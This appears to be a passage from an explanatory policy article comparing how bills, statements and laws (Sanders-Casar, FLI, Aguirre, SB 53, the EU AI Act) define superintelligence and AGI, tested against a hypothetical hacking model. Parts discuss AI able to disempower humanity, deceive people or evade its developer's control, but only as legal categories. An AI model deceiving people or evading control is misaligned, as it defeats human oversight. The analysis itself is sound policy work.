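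*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their proposal, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and an AI has to meet only one. The first is about performance, and its wording has varied. The press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". The summary refers to systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the text introduced on September 23 covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks.

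Someone could go to prison under one wording but not the other. Suppose officials list 100 kinds of mental work, and an AI equals a typical worker at 40 of them and is worse at the other 60. Forty is arguably a "broad range", so the AI might be illegal under the summary's wording, but it would be legal under the version Stan describes because it doesn't beat people at any of them. Today's leading models match ordinary people at many tasks, so the summary's wording might have banned products already on sale. Neither wording specifies which humans the AI has to match or beat, and American courts can strike down a criminal law if it is too vague for people to tell what it forbids.

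The other definition, based on power, covers AI with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", and the summary adds "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the introduced version also covers the destruction of humanity. This is close to "takeover-capable AI". A ban on such AI isn't circular, since nobody is using the definition to prove that it exists. But a violation would be difficult to prove, because a prosecutor would have to convince a jury that an AI could disempower humanity when it had never tried. The word "undermining" makes the definition harder to interpret, because a successful disinformation campaign could undermine a government without making humanity less powerful.

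Casar has also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Such systems include those that can help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign. Officials could test for these abilities before anyone was hurt. But a chatbot can deceive people in a party game, so a literal ban on AI that can deceive would cover far more systems than the ban on superintelligence would.

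The bill would immediately pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules.

The hacking model does not meet the performance definition, and it is debatable whether it meets the power definition. A prosecutor could argue that it might shut down power grids and government networks everywhere. The company would reply that even a terrible blackout is not lasting disempowerment, and that an AI that can't plan a trip is unlikely to be able to plan a world takeover. The company seems to have the better argument, unless the model could get help from people or other AIs. The pause would still apply, because 4.5 × 10^25 is over the limit. The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and Sanders and Casar give unauthorized cyberattacks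 as an example.

The bill has little chance in the current Congress, and other federal drafts rely on different terms. The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, lists "Artificial General Intelligence" and "Frontier AI Model" among her bill's defined terms but not superintelligence. Representative Jay Obernolte's draft defines "frontier model" and "catastrophic risk", according to his office's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary*. Sanders had already tried a simpler approach in March. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. An inspector can see whether someone is building a data center without knowing anything about intelligence, but the moratorium would also stop data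 centers meant for harmless software.

### An appeal and a proposal

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the risks of powerful technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it.

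The statement's definition is demanding and based only on performance. An AI that matched people at most tasks without surpassing them could be a superintelligence under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill but not under the statement. The signatories describe the dangers separately, so a reader can accept their definition and still dispute that superintelligence would be dangerous. They leave open whether "all humans" means each person or everyone working together. This ambiguity matters less in an appeal than in a law, because legislators would have to write their own wording anyway. The prohibition clearly does not cover the hacking model.

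The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the institute, had published a more detailed plan in March. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would stop development earlier, at AGI. He considers "human-level AI" too vague and instead defines AGI as the combination of three properties:

- **autonomy**, or independence of action
- **generality**, or breadth and adaptability
- **intelligence**, or competence at cognitive tasks

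A chess program lacks generality, and a chatbot that answers one question at a time has little autonomy. Full AGI would have autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable people. Aguirre thinks this combination makes people so effective and would allow AI to replace them entirely.

Aguirre would make developers of systems that combine all three properties strictly liable, so they would have to pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems could be shielded from this liability. A company unsure whether its product counted as highly autonomous could therefore make it clearly less autonomous. This would reduce the need for an exact boundary, though a court would still have to draw one if a company left its product's status unclear.

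Aguirre would also limit how much computing power anyone could use to train or run an AI. Limiting training restricts how capable a model can become, and limiting the power used to run it restricts how fast it can operate. He suggests enforcing the limits partly through security features built into AI chips, which is feasible because only a handful of companies make the chips.

The hacking model is autonomous and extremely competent in its own field, but it lacks generality, so it falls outside the combination that Aguirre considers most dangerous. He would still regulate specialized systems in proportion to their risks, and a superhuman hacker should rank high on that scale even though it doesn't meet his definition of AGI.

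For Aguirre, superintelligence goes beyond AGI. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes it as AI that outperforms "collective human expertise", which specifies whom it has to outperform. The same page calls superintelligence "by definition unpredictable by us", and Aguirre argues elsewhere that we could not control something we can neither understand nor predict. This runs into the circularity objection, because being better than people doesn't make an AI unpredictable in every way that matters. Even people who can't predict a strong chess program's next move can predict that it will win and that its owner can turn it off. It would take a separate argument to show whether people could turn off a superintelligence.

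### Laws that count operations

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", which are broad, adaptable models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have additional duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can try to show that it does not.

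The number of operations is easy to estimate. For a typical language model, it is about six times the number of parameters in the model multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. If the hacking model has 500 billion parameters and read 15 trillion tokens, the calculation is

$$6 \times (5 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 4.5 \times 10^{25}$$

A company can do this calculation before training starts, when nobody knows how the model will score on any test. Computing power is also hard to hide, because large amounts require expensive chips and a lot of electricity. Definitions based on what a finished AI can do lack these advantages.

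But the count is only a proxy for danger. A model that translates leases may take as many operations to train as one that attacks hospitals. Better training methods also make a fixed threshold less strict over time. If they halved the computation needed each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 6 × 10^24 in four years, which is below all of these thresholds. Hawley and Blumenthal anticipate this by requiring the Department of Energy to propose rules that account for more efficient algorithms. The training count also leaves out the computing power used to run a model, which can matter a great deal in a long hacking attempt.

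SB 53 addresses loss of control in its definition of "catastrophic risk", which is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Developers covered by the law have to plan for these harms. Coverage depends on the number of operations used to train a model, so an official doesn't have to show that the model could do any of this before applying the law to its developer.

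The EU's threshold is low enough to include the hacking model, but it applies only to general-purpose models, which the law defines as those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The company could argue that its model is competent at only one, in which case the number of operations would be irrelevant. California's definition also requires a model designed for generality.

| Text | What it covers | Is the hacking model covered? |
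|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Superintelligence: all three conditions. Duties: over 10^26 operations | No |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Superintelligence: beats people at most tasks, or could disempower humanity. Pause: 10^25 operations or more | Probably not as superintelligence, but the pause applies |
| Public statement | AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
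| Aguirre's proposal | Autonomy, generality and intelligence combined; limits on computing power | Not as AGI, but some oversight would apply |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | No |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with more duties above 10^25 operations | Only if it counts as general-purpose |

The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would most clearly apply to the dangerous model, but it would apply equally to the lease translator. OpenAI's threshold for hacking would distinguish the two, but that policy binds only OpenAI.

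### Who gets to define it

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that whoever sets the working definition of AGI gains power by deciding when people can announce that it has arrived. Such an announcement can move share prices, change research priorities, and start or delay regulation. The paper recommends asking who wrote a definition, who benefits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who can revise it. People should be as wary of a definition written by a company that profits from it as of a safety standard written by the firm that has to follow it, though the profit alone doesn't make the definition wrong.

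The paper calls a government's ability to challenge and revise such definitions "definitional sovereignty". For example, a country with no large AI companies might copy OpenAI's definition into its own law. If nobody there could test a model, the country would depend on OpenAI to tell it when the law applied.

In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) call companies' definitions "very clearly political instruments". They argue that OpenAI's emphasis on economically valuable work helps justify its business and influences what regulators ask it to prove. They also suggest that the AGI threshold in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft may have rewarded delay and ambiguity. A ban would create similar incentives. Companies now gain publicity by announcing that AGI has arrived, but under the Sanders-Casar bill a similar claim about superintelligence could become evidence in a criminal trial. A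 company could also stop at 9.9 × 10^25 operations to stay under a limit of 10^26.

Governments also have an interest in how the word is used. In September 2026, President Donald Trump issued an executive order renaming artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". According to Roll Call, he told the United Nations that "artificial" makes it "sound fake". Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) argues that the change is about more than terminology, because "superintelligence" already refers to machines that outthink the best human minds. If officials call a spam filter super intelligence, a proposal to ban superintelligence sounds as if it would ban spam filters too. A court would normally follow the definition in the law itself, but a voter answering a poll has no such definition to consult.

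The power to revise a definition is less visible than the definition itself but may matter more. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition of an "advanced" system, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by resolution. The European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold unless the European Parliament or member governments object. The European approach is quicker, which is useful when training methods change every few months, but it gives unelected officials more influence over which companies the law affects.

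Legislators don't have to wait for a definition everybody accepts. *Keep the Future Human* concedes that its categories are "reductive" but defends them because they correspond to important changes in how AI affects society. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Laws often draw lines that are partly arbitrary. A voting age of eighteen is an imprecise measure of who is wise enough to vote, but it is much easier to apply than a test of wisdom. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* is compatible with this, since it focuses on how to choose a definition fairly and doesn't expect more evidence about AI to settle the meaning of AGI.

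A legal definition can be cruder when the consequences of falling under it are milder. If a threshold of 10^26 operations covers a harmless translation model, its developer has to take part in some unnecessary testing, whereas under a vague ban an engineer could go to prison for the same model. Failing to cover a dangerous model also matters. The hacking model would escape most of these rules, and its customers and victims might assume that the law had dealt with it. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk even if it is below the threshold. That would help with a dangerous model that took few operations to train, provided somebody discovered what it could do before it was used.
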